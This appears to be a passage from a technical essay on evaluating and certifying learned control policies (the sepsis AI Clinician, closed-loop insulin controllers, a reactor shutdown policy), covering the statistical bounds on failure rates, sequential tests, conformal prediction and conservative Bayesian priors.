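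In *Restrictive or Liberal Transfusion Strategy in Myocardial Infarction and Anemia*, Jeffrey Carson and colleagues (2023) studied 3,504 anaemic patients who had had a heart attack. Within 30 days, 16.9% of patients with a threshold of 7 or 8 had died or had another heart attack, compared with 14.5% of those with a threshold of 10. Chance could also explain this difference, but unlike the earlier one, it favours the higher threshold.

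The two results make it plausible that the best threshold varies between patients, which is the argument for an individualised policy, but they don't show that any particular individualised policy works. Katherine Deans, Peter Minneci and colleagues (2007), in *Randomization in Clinical Trials of Titrated Therapies*, point out that before the 1999 trial doctors already considered heart disease when deciding whether to transfuse. The trial didn't test that judgement, because each arm replaced it with a single threshold.

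The trial data can still test some individualised policies, such as one that uses a threshold of 10 for patients with heart disease and 7 for everybody else. The trial assigned each patient one of these two thresholds with equal probability, so about 419 of the 838 patients got the threshold this policy would have chosen, and each of them is given a weight of 2. The weight stays at 2 however many blood tests follow, because the trial randomised each patient only once. With about a fifth of patients dying, 419 patients are enough to estimate the death rate to within about 4 percentage points.

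Such a reanalysis could not test a threshold of 6, because neither arm used it. It also could not test a policy that starts a patient at a threshold of 7 and raises it to 10 on the third day because the pulse has risen, since no patient changed arms during the trial.

### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Because doctors disagree about the doses, hospital records have some of the overlap that a fixed rule's logs lack.

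Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues (2018) relied on this in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 intensive-care stays and tested it on about 79,000 from a separate database. They sorted patients into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, and the policy chose a combination every four hours. They estimated by importance weighting that the policy would do better than the doctors had. They also reported that patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations died least often.

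The records covered up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 steps. If doctors had given the recommended combination half the time, only one in 262,144 patients with full-length records would have received it at all 18 steps, and the test data held fewer than a third of that number of patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Omer Gottesman and colleagues (2018) used sepsis as their example in warning that such estimates can rest on very few patients and can be distorted by unrecorded information. For example, a doctor may raise the dose because a patient looks grey. If the patient dies, the database shows the high dose and the death but not the reason for either.

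The low death rate among matched patients can be explained in a similar way, even if the policy is no good at choosing doses. The sickest patients tend to get the most extreme doses, so a policy that recommended moderate doses for everyone would differ most from the treatment given to the patients most likely to die. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether the policy had learned optimal treatment.

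Later work was more modest. In *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Paul Festor, Komorowski and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous dosing situations. The policy recommended fewer hazardous doses than doctors had given in three of them, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. The team also retrained the policy to avoid such doses. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, by Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), examined only when to start vasopressin. With fewer possible actions, more patients in the records have treatment that matches the policy's recommendations, which is an improvement. But both studies relied on past records, and neither let a policy control a patient's treatment.

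### From fixed suspension to closed-loop insulin

Developers of insulin pumps moved more slowly, running new trials as they gave the controller more to do. The earliest automatic safeguard was a fixed threshold rule that stopped insulin when the sensor showed low glucose. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomly assigned 247 people prone to low glucose at night to a pump with or without this feature. The pump stopped for up to two hours, nearly always at 70 milligrams per decilitre. Over three months, people with the feature had 1.5 night-time lows a week, compared with 2.2 for the others, and a measure combining the depth and duration of each low was 37.5% smaller. Their average glucose, judged by a blood test, was no worse within a preset margin.

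All four people who had severe lows were in the control group. If the feature made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 15, so the trial gives only weak evidence about severe lows, the rarest and worst outcome.

It gives better evidence about the effects of stopping insulin. After more than 1,400 nighttime stops that lasted the full two hours, glucose averaged 93 mg/dL when the pump restarted and 169 mg/dL two hours later. Nobody developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that too little insulin can cause. Those figures still apply to a later controller that stops insulin for the same length of time from a similar glucose level, whatever rule triggers the stop.

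The next kind of controller stops insulin when it predicts a low from the glucose trend, before glucose reaches the threshold. In *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children*, Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) had 103 people use it for three weeks and an ordinary sensor-equipped pump for another three, in random order. Participants spent an average of 3.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with prediction and 4.5% without, and average glucose did not rise. Neither arm used a fixed stopping threshold, so the trial did not show that prediction improves on one. Suspension in general has good support. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants.

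A closed-loop system can also give extra insulin, which can itself cause a low, and trials of suspension contain no evidence about that risk. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to such a system and 56 to a sensor-equipped pump. Time in the target range of 70 to 180 rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the control group. Time below 70 was also about 13 minutes a day lower with the closed loop. Nobody in either group had a severe low, but half a year of use by 112 people is only 56 patient-years, which is compatible with a true rate of about one severe low every 19 patient-years.

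In March 2019 the trial team also found a new cause of failure, a software error that could wrongly stop insulin for several hours or give an unwanted dose when delivery restarted. No serious harm followed, but 33 people had to go without the automatic mode for up to four weeks. A service record of pumps that can only stop insulin, however long, would contain no unwanted dose of this kind.

Brown, Beck and colleagues then compared the closed loop directly with predictive suspension in *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (2020). The 109 participants had used the closed loop for six months, and either kept it or switched to predictive suspension for three more. Time in range was 5.9 percentage points higher with the closed loop, while time below 54, a more dangerous level, was about the same. The gain from the more complex controller was therefore mostly in avoiding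 high glucose. Researchers ran a separate 16-week trial for children aged 6 to 13, *A Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (2020), instead of assuming that results from teenagers and adults would apply.

*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* later covered more than 9,000 people using the same system in everyday life. Their time in range rose by over 10 percentage points, as in the trials. The analysis includes only people who used the system for 12 months in a row, so it leaves out anyone who gave it up because it worked badly.

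### A network that imitates a tested controller

A group at the University of Virginia had an insulin controller that used model predictive control, which forecasts glucose under different doses and chooses among them. The forecasts need more computing power than a small pump has, so the group trained a neural network to reproduce the controller's doses. According to the protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the original controller already had an FDA exemption for use in studies and had been through three randomised trials before the network took over the dosing.

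The group did not treat that history as sufficient, so it compared the network with the original in a randomised crossover trial. Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original, and that the network needed a sixth of the computing. Three hundred hours with each controller can reveal a large difference between them, but are unlikely to reveal one that appears only rarely.

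A later version shrank the network from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, reports that 99% of this version's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin, with no deviations when glucose was below 70. This is encouraging, but a certifier would also ask about the other 1%, which is about three doses a day if the system sets one every five minutes. Agreement below 70 also covers only part of the danger, because the insulin that causes low glucose enters the body earlier, while glucose is still higher.

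In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used the small network for one week and their usual systems for another. Time in range was 66.4% with the network and 63.3% with the usual systems. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the network and 0.9% with the usual systems. Six people are too few to tell whether either difference is real. An at-home trial with a target of 40 people began in September 2025, according to PlainTrial, a site that copies trial registrations.

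If the network gives nearly the same dose as the fixed rule in every situation, evidence about how those doses affect the body still applies, and patients have no reason to behave differently. The network will also share the rule's weaknesses. Evidence about the causes of failure does not carry over, because the network and its conversion to run on the pump can go wrong in ways the rule could not.

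Small disagreements can also accumulate, since one odd dose leads to glucose levels that the original would not have produced and that the network may not have seen in training. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) proved that if a policy disagrees with its teacher in a share *ε* of the situations the teacher meets, and each step costs at most 1, the extra cost over *T* steps is at most *T*²*ε*. With *ε* at 1% and 20 steps, that limit is 4, compared with 0.2 if mistakes never led to further mistakes. Engineers should therefore measure agreement in the situations that the network brings about.

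They can do this easily, because the teacher is a program that will compute a dose for any readings they choose. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network in Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser also replaced an algorithm, one that needed heavy computing. Engineers could therefore check the network's answers against the algorithm's.

The reactor company has no such teacher. Its only tested controller is the 90 °C rule, and copying that perfectly would gain nothing. The engineers could write a rule by hand that uses all three readings, test it, and train a network to copy it, but if the handwritten rule runs on the plant's computer, they may as well install it. For the company's learned policy, they can still use the old evidence for the frequency of pump failures and the physics of the batch, but they need new tests to measure the miss rate.

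## Bounding the failure rate from tests

Any bound on the miss rate calculated from tests assumes that the policy has the same chance *p* of missing every demand, as in the urn model, and that no test affects another. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, consider these assumptions reasonable for nuclear protection systems, where a year may pass between demands.

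### No misses

The chance of catching *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the team sees no misses, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For the company's limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact equation gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 = 29,955.8, so the team needs 29,956 demands without a miss.

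This bound is one-sided. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a table in IEC 61508 gives two-sided intervals, which also guard against the failure rate being lower than stated. That protection is unnecessary, and at 95% confidence it would raise the number of tests to about 36,900.

A zero-failure test can reject good policies. A policy that fails on 1 in 100,000 demands has a tenth of the maximum allowed failure rate, but it would still fail on at least one of the 29,956 test demands in about 26% of test campaigns.

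### One or more misses

If the policy misses *k* demands, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Misses | Demands needed to show 1 in 10,000 | Observed rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 2.1 |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 3.2 |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 4.8 |
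| 10 | about 169,600 | 5.9 |

If the company decides beforehand to run 47,400 demands and allow one miss, the policy that misses 1 in 100,000 demands passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. A policy only slightly better than the limit needs far more tests, because the team has to distinguish it from one slightly worse than the limit.

The textbook approximation adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed failure rate, which works badly when failures are rare. If there are no failures, the standard error is zero, so the upper bound is zero too. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies bought from outside suppliers, uses the Clopper–Pearson method because such approximations are unreliable near 0 and 1.

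### When Hoeffding's inequality is too loose

Some certification proposals use Hoeffding's inequality instead:

$$p_U = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With no misses, the company would need about 150 million demands to get this bound down to 1 in 10,000. The inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it must also cover results that vary much more than rare failures do. When there are no failures, it requires 1/(2*p*) times as many demands as the exact method, which is 10 times as many for a 5% limit and 5,000 times as many for the company's limit.

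The difference is very large at the failure rates aviation requires. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that developers use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples they need to show a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, which comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million tests a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The exact method needs 4.6 billion tests without a failure, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

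Levy and Perl's method estimates, for each of many images, how often small disturbances would make the network misclassify it, and then averages the estimates. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to an average of fractions, so they don't simply count failures. But the method obtains each fraction by fitting a normal curve to the network's scores, and in one check against exact counts it was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is 1.7 million times the target. It also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes. Their automatic braking example illustrates the procedure but isn't a full empirical test.

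Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid lower bound on an average reward, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. GS and colleagues measured a mean reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs, but their lower bound was −278 because the bound depends on the range of possible rewards, which was 20,000 points.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to show at 95% confidence. That is 342,000 years on one test rig, or 34 years on 10,000 rigs. (Driverless cars face the same problem in miles.)

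In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli set a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that at that failure rate, a tester would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

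Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from repairing each fault as it was found, using data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

They also did not accept that three separately written programs could solve the problem by voting. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the failures are independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on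 a million inputs, shared errors were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. A company that trained three networks in the same simulator would have little reason to expect fewer shared errors.

### How far the argument extends

Littlewood and Strigini agree that nobody can show such extreme reliability before a system enters service, but they object to applying this conclusion to modest targets. The main software protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, partly because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence by statistical testing. For a target of 1 in 1,000, 2,995 demands without a failure are enough to give 95% confidence.

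Computers have also made tests faster to run. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports that a simple test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run the 4.61 million passing tests needed to show a failure rate of at most 1 in a million, at 99% confidence, in under eight minutes. He concedes that a failure-rate target set per hour would require millions of hours of testing, which is barely plausible.

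Butler and Finelli had already calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month met even their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second. The reactor policy, with five demands a year, is much closer to the system with monthly inputs. Even if each simulated demand takes a minute, one computer can run 30,000 in three weeks.

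Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that with fast simulation, the weak points become the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much a team can show depends on the system and on the evidence the team can collect about it.

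People have drawn opposite conclusions from the infeasibility argument. Some experts want authorities to stop asking for failure probabilities that nobody can demonstrate, and to require better engineering practices instead. Others say the same difficulty justifies aviation's existing process-based certification. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years of good service from software developed under the DO-178 standards. Littlewood and Strigini replied the same year that this is itself a statistical argument, and an incomplete one, because it doesn't show how many of those systems achieved the required rate or that following the standard was the reason. Their objection seems right, and it matters more for learned policies, which have no comparable service record.

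### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the team plans for 29,956 demands, sees one miss, and carries on to 47,400 because the table allows one miss there. A policy exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team is willing to extend the test up to five times in this way, the figure rises to about 13%. With no limit on extensions, the policy is certain to pass eventually. (Stopping early to reject a policy is harmless, because it can only make a pass less likely.)

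GS and colleagues suggest testing "adaptively", adding runs if certification still looks feasible from the early results. If a team does this with ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds, the bounds no longer hold at their stated confidence level.

An anytime-valid test avoids the problem. One way to build one is as a series of bets against the claim that the policy's miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse. The team starts with £1 of imaginary money. After each demand, it multiplies its money by

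$$\frac{1-0.00001}{1-0.0001}\ \text{if the policy catches it,}\qquad \frac{0.00001}{0.0001}=0.1\ \text{if it misses}$$

If the miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the bets are fair, and if it is higher, the team loses money on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, a team that starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The team can therefore check its total after every demand and certify the policy as soon as it has £20, while keeping the chance of wrongly certifying it to at most 5%.

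With no misses, the team reaches £20 after about 33,300 demands, 11% more than in the fixed test. Each miss adds about 25,600 demands. The policy that misses 1 in 100,000 is practically certain to pass eventually, after about 44,700 demands on average, but it would fail the fixed zero-failure test a quarter of the time. The team must choose the 0.00001 in the formula before testing. A poor choice lengthens the test but doesn't invalidate it.

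*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated teams that compared two equally good robot policies after every 100 runs, up to 1,200. Teams using McNemar's test wrongly promoted the new policy 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate. With two anytime-valid tests, the error rates were 0.3% and 0.7%. When the new policy was 8 percentage points better, these two tests detected the improvement in 61% and 86% of cases, after an average of 920 and 700 runs.

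Sequential testing can also reduce the number of trials. In the procedure from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator sets the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then decides after each pair of trials whether to continue. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports savings of 25% to 35% over fixed-size tests, or about 500 to 700 simulations. For the reactor, simulated demands are easy to run, so a fixed plan is simpler. A sequential plan makes more sense when each trial uses real equipment.

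### Why conformal prediction answers a different question

Conformal prediction uses past results to produce a set of possible outcomes that should contain the next one with a stated probability. It suits tasks such as predicting a range for the next batch's peak temperature. Some researchers have also used it to certify failure rates, but *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) shows why that doesn't work.

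For the reactor, the method could predict "caught" for the next demand if the policy has missed none of 29,956 test demands, and "caught or missed" otherwise. The theorem guarantees that in at least 95% of test campaigns, the prediction will be right for at least 99.99% of future demands. A policy that misses 1 demand in 100 will almost certainly miss some of the test demands, so the method will predict "caught or missed", which is always right. The guarantee therefore holds even though this policy's miss rate is 100 times the limit.

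A binomial interval bounds *p* itself, which is what the certifier wants to know. It is easy to confuse with the conformal method because both use the same binomial sum. If an applicant sets the conformal threshold after counting the misses, the result can equal the Clopper–Pearson bound, but the conformal theorem requires the threshold to be fixed in advance. Coppola and Mazo identify three papers from 2024 that made invalid safety claims by setting the threshold afterwards. An applicant with such a certificate should recalculate it as a binomial bound.

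### Recent tests of learned policies

GS and colleagues tested 12 policies, one for each combination of four training methods and three simulated robot tasks. They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes under every noise setting. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a safety limit. To pass, a policy needed an upper bound on its failure rate of at most 5%, with 90% confidence across nine noise settings together.

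Without added noise, only two policies passed. One of the rejected policies completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%. Another failed 4.6% of the time, and the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. It was rejected only because the bound was corrected for looking at nine settings. At 90% confidence for that setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

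The result also depends on the safety limit. Across nine settings with small adversarial disturbances, one passing policy had an average bound of 3.3% when the limit was 100, but 47.5% when it was 25, its developers' target for average cost in training. The team trained each policy only once, so the results apply to those 12 networks and not to the training methods in general.

Researchers can run far fewer tests on real robots. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that they commonly run fewer than 50. Even 50 successes in 50 tests would show, at 95% confidence, only that a policy fails less than about 1 time in 17.

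Vincent and colleagues trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup, then ran 50 trials in each of two new settings. With other objects on the table, none of them red, the robot succeeded 38 times, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, and the lower bound was 3.5%.

The randomized bound is slightly tighter than the Clopper–Pearson bound because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. It is mathematically sound but a poor choice for a certificate, because two evaluators with the same results can report different bounds. Also, when every trial succeeds, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the reported lower bound on the success rate is 100%.

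### Tests from the wrong mix of demands

These bounds apply only to the mix of demands in the test. Suppose a policy misses 1 in 1,000 fast demands and no slow ones. If 20% of demands in service are fast, it misses 2 in 10,000 overall, twice the company's limit. It would have a 0.25% chance of passing the zero-failure test if the test used the same mix, but a 22% chance if only 5% of the test demands were fast.

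The certifier can look for this error by comparing the share of each kind of demand in the test with the plant's records. If the true shares are uncertain, the company can bound the miss rate for each kind separately and then combine the bounds using the worst plausible mix. (If engineers can prove that the policy handles some kinds correctly, they only need to sample the rest.)

It is hard to guess which differences matter. In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, changing the colour of the object and the floor made a policy that picked up a can perform much worse, but a new colour hardly affected one that lifted a cube. In tests by GS and colleagues, one policy failed 3.0% of the time with 10% noise in its actions but 38.9% of the time with 5% noise in its sensor readings.

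Daniels and Tudor use such errors as an argument against statistical testing, giving the example of software whose behaviour depends on the date. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the tester should sample the dates when people will use the software, and that a badly drawn sample is no reason to abandon sampling.

### Tests that repeat one another

Suppose engineers create their 29,956 demands by making ten slight variations of each of about 3,000 pump failures. If all ten versions of a failure always give the same result, the engineers have only about 3,000 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

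When there are several misses, this error shows up as clusters, with most of the misses coming from a few pump failures. The results can't reveal it if there are no misses, so the certifier has to examine how the team generated the demands. The simulator should also be reset before each test so that nothing carries over from the previous one. For tests on real equipment, Vincent and colleagues warn against gradual changes such as fading light at sunset.

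Repeating a test from the same starting conditions does not add a new situation, even if the result differs. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, 22 of 100 robot runs changed outcome when repeated from the same start, although the total number of successes stayed the same.

### Misses that the test does not record

If the checking program detects only half of the failures, a clean run of 29,956 demands gives an upper bound of 2 in 10,000. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, more tests will not show how often that kind happens. For example, a checker that records success whenever the inhibitor valve opens would count every late shutdown as a success.

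The company can measure how often the checker flags misses by planting known ones among the test results. If the checker flags all of 59 planted misses, the company can be 95% confident that the checker flags at least 95% of misses like those. The planted misses should include late shutdowns and borderline cases, since any checker will flag an obvious miss such as a vessel at 200 °C.

### Choosing the best of many policies

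Suppose the company trains 20 policies, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and submits one that passes the zero-failure test. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so if their failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The company could then report 29,956 demands without a failure and not mention the other 19 policies.

One remedy is to choose the policy with one set of demands and certify it with another. The other is to divide the 5% by 20, which only doubles the requirement, to about 59,900 demands without a miss, so a company that tried many policies has no good reason to hide how many it tried. The method in *AnyRank* (2026) for ranking several robot policies stays valid with small samples and early stopping.

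A policy that scores highest by luck will do worse on new tests. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, choosing a saved version of a policy by its measured score led to a success rate on new tests 5.6 to 10 percentage points lower than taking the last version.

### Retesting after a repair

If the policy misses demand number 12,000, the engineers will want to find the cause, retrain the policy and run the tests again. If the retrained policy handles all the old demands but keeps missing new ones, the engineers have fitted it to the old ones. The retrained policy is also a new policy, so the company can't count the old version's 11,999 successes.

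Even with fresh demands for each attempt, the company would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts if every repair produced another policy exactly at the limit. It can keep that chance to at most 5%, however many attempts it makes, by dividing the 5% among them in advance, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The first attempt then needs about 36,900 demands without a miss, and the second about 43,800. Because the required number depends on how many attempts came before, the certifier should ask for a record of every version the company tested, including those that failed.

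## Adding prior evidence to the test results

A classical bound uses only the test results, so the company needs 29,956 demands without a miss however long its engineers spent checking the policy. An assessor (the certifier, or an expert working for one) may also know that independent engineers verified part of the design, or that an earlier version ran for years at another plant. If this evidence could count, a good policy might need fewer tests.

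Assessors usually combine prior evidence with test results by Bayesian inference. Before testing, the assessor states how probable each failure rate is, which gives a prior distribution. Bayes' theorem is then used to update the prior with the results. The prior has little effect on the updated estimate when the tests contain many failures, but can largely determine it when they contain none.

### How much belief an extreme target needs

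In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined how far prior belief could help with very demanding targets. In a simple case, a system fails at a constant but unknown rate. Before testing, the assessor gives it an even chance of running for *b* hours without a failure, using an exponential curve as the prior for the rate. If it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

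$$R(t) = \frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}$$

An assessor who starts out knowing almost nothing has *b* close to zero. After 1,000 clean hours, this assessor can give the system only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An even chance of surviving a million would require starting with *b* at 999,000, which means believing nearly the whole claim before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability an assessor can validate, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets. The reactor's target is far more modest, so prior evidence could make a real difference, though it could also do harm if the assessor states it carelessly.

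### Unearned confidence from an ordinary prior

Suppose the assessor is 75% confident that the policy misses at most 1 demand in 100,000, and has no opinion beyond that. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, so the assessor picks a convenient one that agrees with the 75%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses such a distribution for comparison, a Beta distribution with its first parameter set to 0.03.

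That curve also assigns a 57% probability to a failure rate below 1 in a billion, which the assessor never claimed. With this prior, about 1,200 demands without a miss would give 95% confidence that the policy meets the company's limit of 1 in 10,000, but most of that confidence would come from the shape of the curve.

A flat prior treats all error rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It gives the policy an even chance of missing more than half of all demands, so it ignores whatever the assessor knew, even though it may seem neutral. With this prior, the policy must handle 29,955 demands without a miss, one fewer than in the classical test.

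### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs the assessor is prepared to defend. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in 2011. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to tests that include failures.

In the simplest form, the assessor states one belief, that the failure rate is at most *ε* with probability *θ*. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the rate is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than *ε*.

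A policy with failure rate *x* has a chance of (1 − *x*)ⁿ of passing *n* demands without a miss, and this chance falls as *x* rises. The probability *θ* has to lie somewhere between 0 and *ε*. It supports the claim least if it all sits at *ε*, where a clean run is least likely. The remaining 1 − *θ* would support the claim if any of it lay between *ε* and *p*, so the least favourable prior puts it above *p*. There it does most damage just above *p*, because a policy that only narrowly fails the claim is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the claim is then at least

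$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

To reach a confidence of *C*, the assessor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{C}{1-C}\cdot\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)}$$

For the reactor, *p* is 1 in 10,000. Let *ε* be 1 in 100,000 and *C* be 95%. If *θ* is 90%, the numerator is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and the denominator is 0.00009, so the policy needs about 8,300 demands without a miss.

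| Prior confidence *θ* that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Demands needed, no misses | Demands needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 | 120,600 |
| 50% | 32,700 | 98,600 |
| 70% | 23,300 | 90,100 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 76,600 |
| 95% | 0 | 69,100 |
| Classical test | 29,956 | 47,400 |

The conservative and classical tests need the same number of failure-free demands when the assessor's prior confidence, *θ*, is about 56%. Below that, the conservative test needs more than the classical one. At 95% it needs none, because the assessor already has the confidence the test is meant to establish.

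The last column assumes that even the best possible policy misses 1 demand in 10 million, because the computer it runs on can break. Without this minimum, a single miss would permanently reduce the confidence to zero. The assessor has said only that a good policy's miss rate is below *ε*, so the least favourable assumption after a miss is that a good policy would be almost perfect and would hardly ever have missed. After one miss, the confident assessor therefore needs about 68,000 extra demands.

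No number of failure-free demands can support a claim stricter than *ε*. To claim 1 in 200,000 later, the company would first have to justify a belief about error rates that low.

### What the 95% means

"95% confidence" means different things in the classical test and the conservative Bayesian one. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, of which 900 are good and miss 1 demand in 100,000, and 100 are bad and miss just over 1 in 10,000. If each faces 8,300 demands, about 828 of the good policies and 44 of the bad ones pass without a miss. Of those that pass, 95% are good, which is what 95% confidence means in the Bayesian test.

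But the shorter test let through 44% of the bad policies, whereas the classical test of 29,956 demands would let through only 5%. The shorter test is acceptable only because bad policies were rare to begin with. The 5% figure doesn't depend on how common bad policies are, so it isn't enough to work out how many of the policies that pass are good. If only 100 of the 1,000 policies were good, the classical test would pass about 74 good policies and 45 bad ones.

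A certificate that says "95% confidence" should therefore state whether that confidence is Bayesian and, if so, the value of *θ*. If the assessor in the 8,300-demand example should have set *θ* to 50% instead of 90%, the same failure-free run supports only 68% confidence.

### What could justify θ for a learned policy

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be sound after long use. The assessor can then allow for doubts about the data.

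The reactor policy has no such history. To support a *θ* of 90% at 95% confidence, the assessor would need 29 comparable policies that had all met the 1-in-100,000 goal. Showing this for each policy would take about 300,000 demands without a miss, or nearly 9 million in total. Someone would also have to argue that 29 networks trained on other plants are comparable to this one.

Zhao and colleagues put more weight on a separate safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a stop. Engineers can verify a simple subsystem by conventional methods. In their example, a developer is 90% confident that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The developer would then need 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as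 human drivers. The classical calculation, from a RAND Corporation study, requires 275 million. If the developer's prior confidence were 10%, it would need 476 million.

Confidence gained in this way applies to the car with its safety subsystem, not to the network alone. If the reactor company justified *θ* by pointing to a conventional backup, it would have to test and certify the policy and the backup together.

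Clean simulation runs can also raise *θ*, as Zhao and colleagues note. The company has to keep those runs out of *n*, or it will count the same evidence twice. New runs from the same simulator only partly solve this problem, because they share the simulator's errors with the earlier runs.

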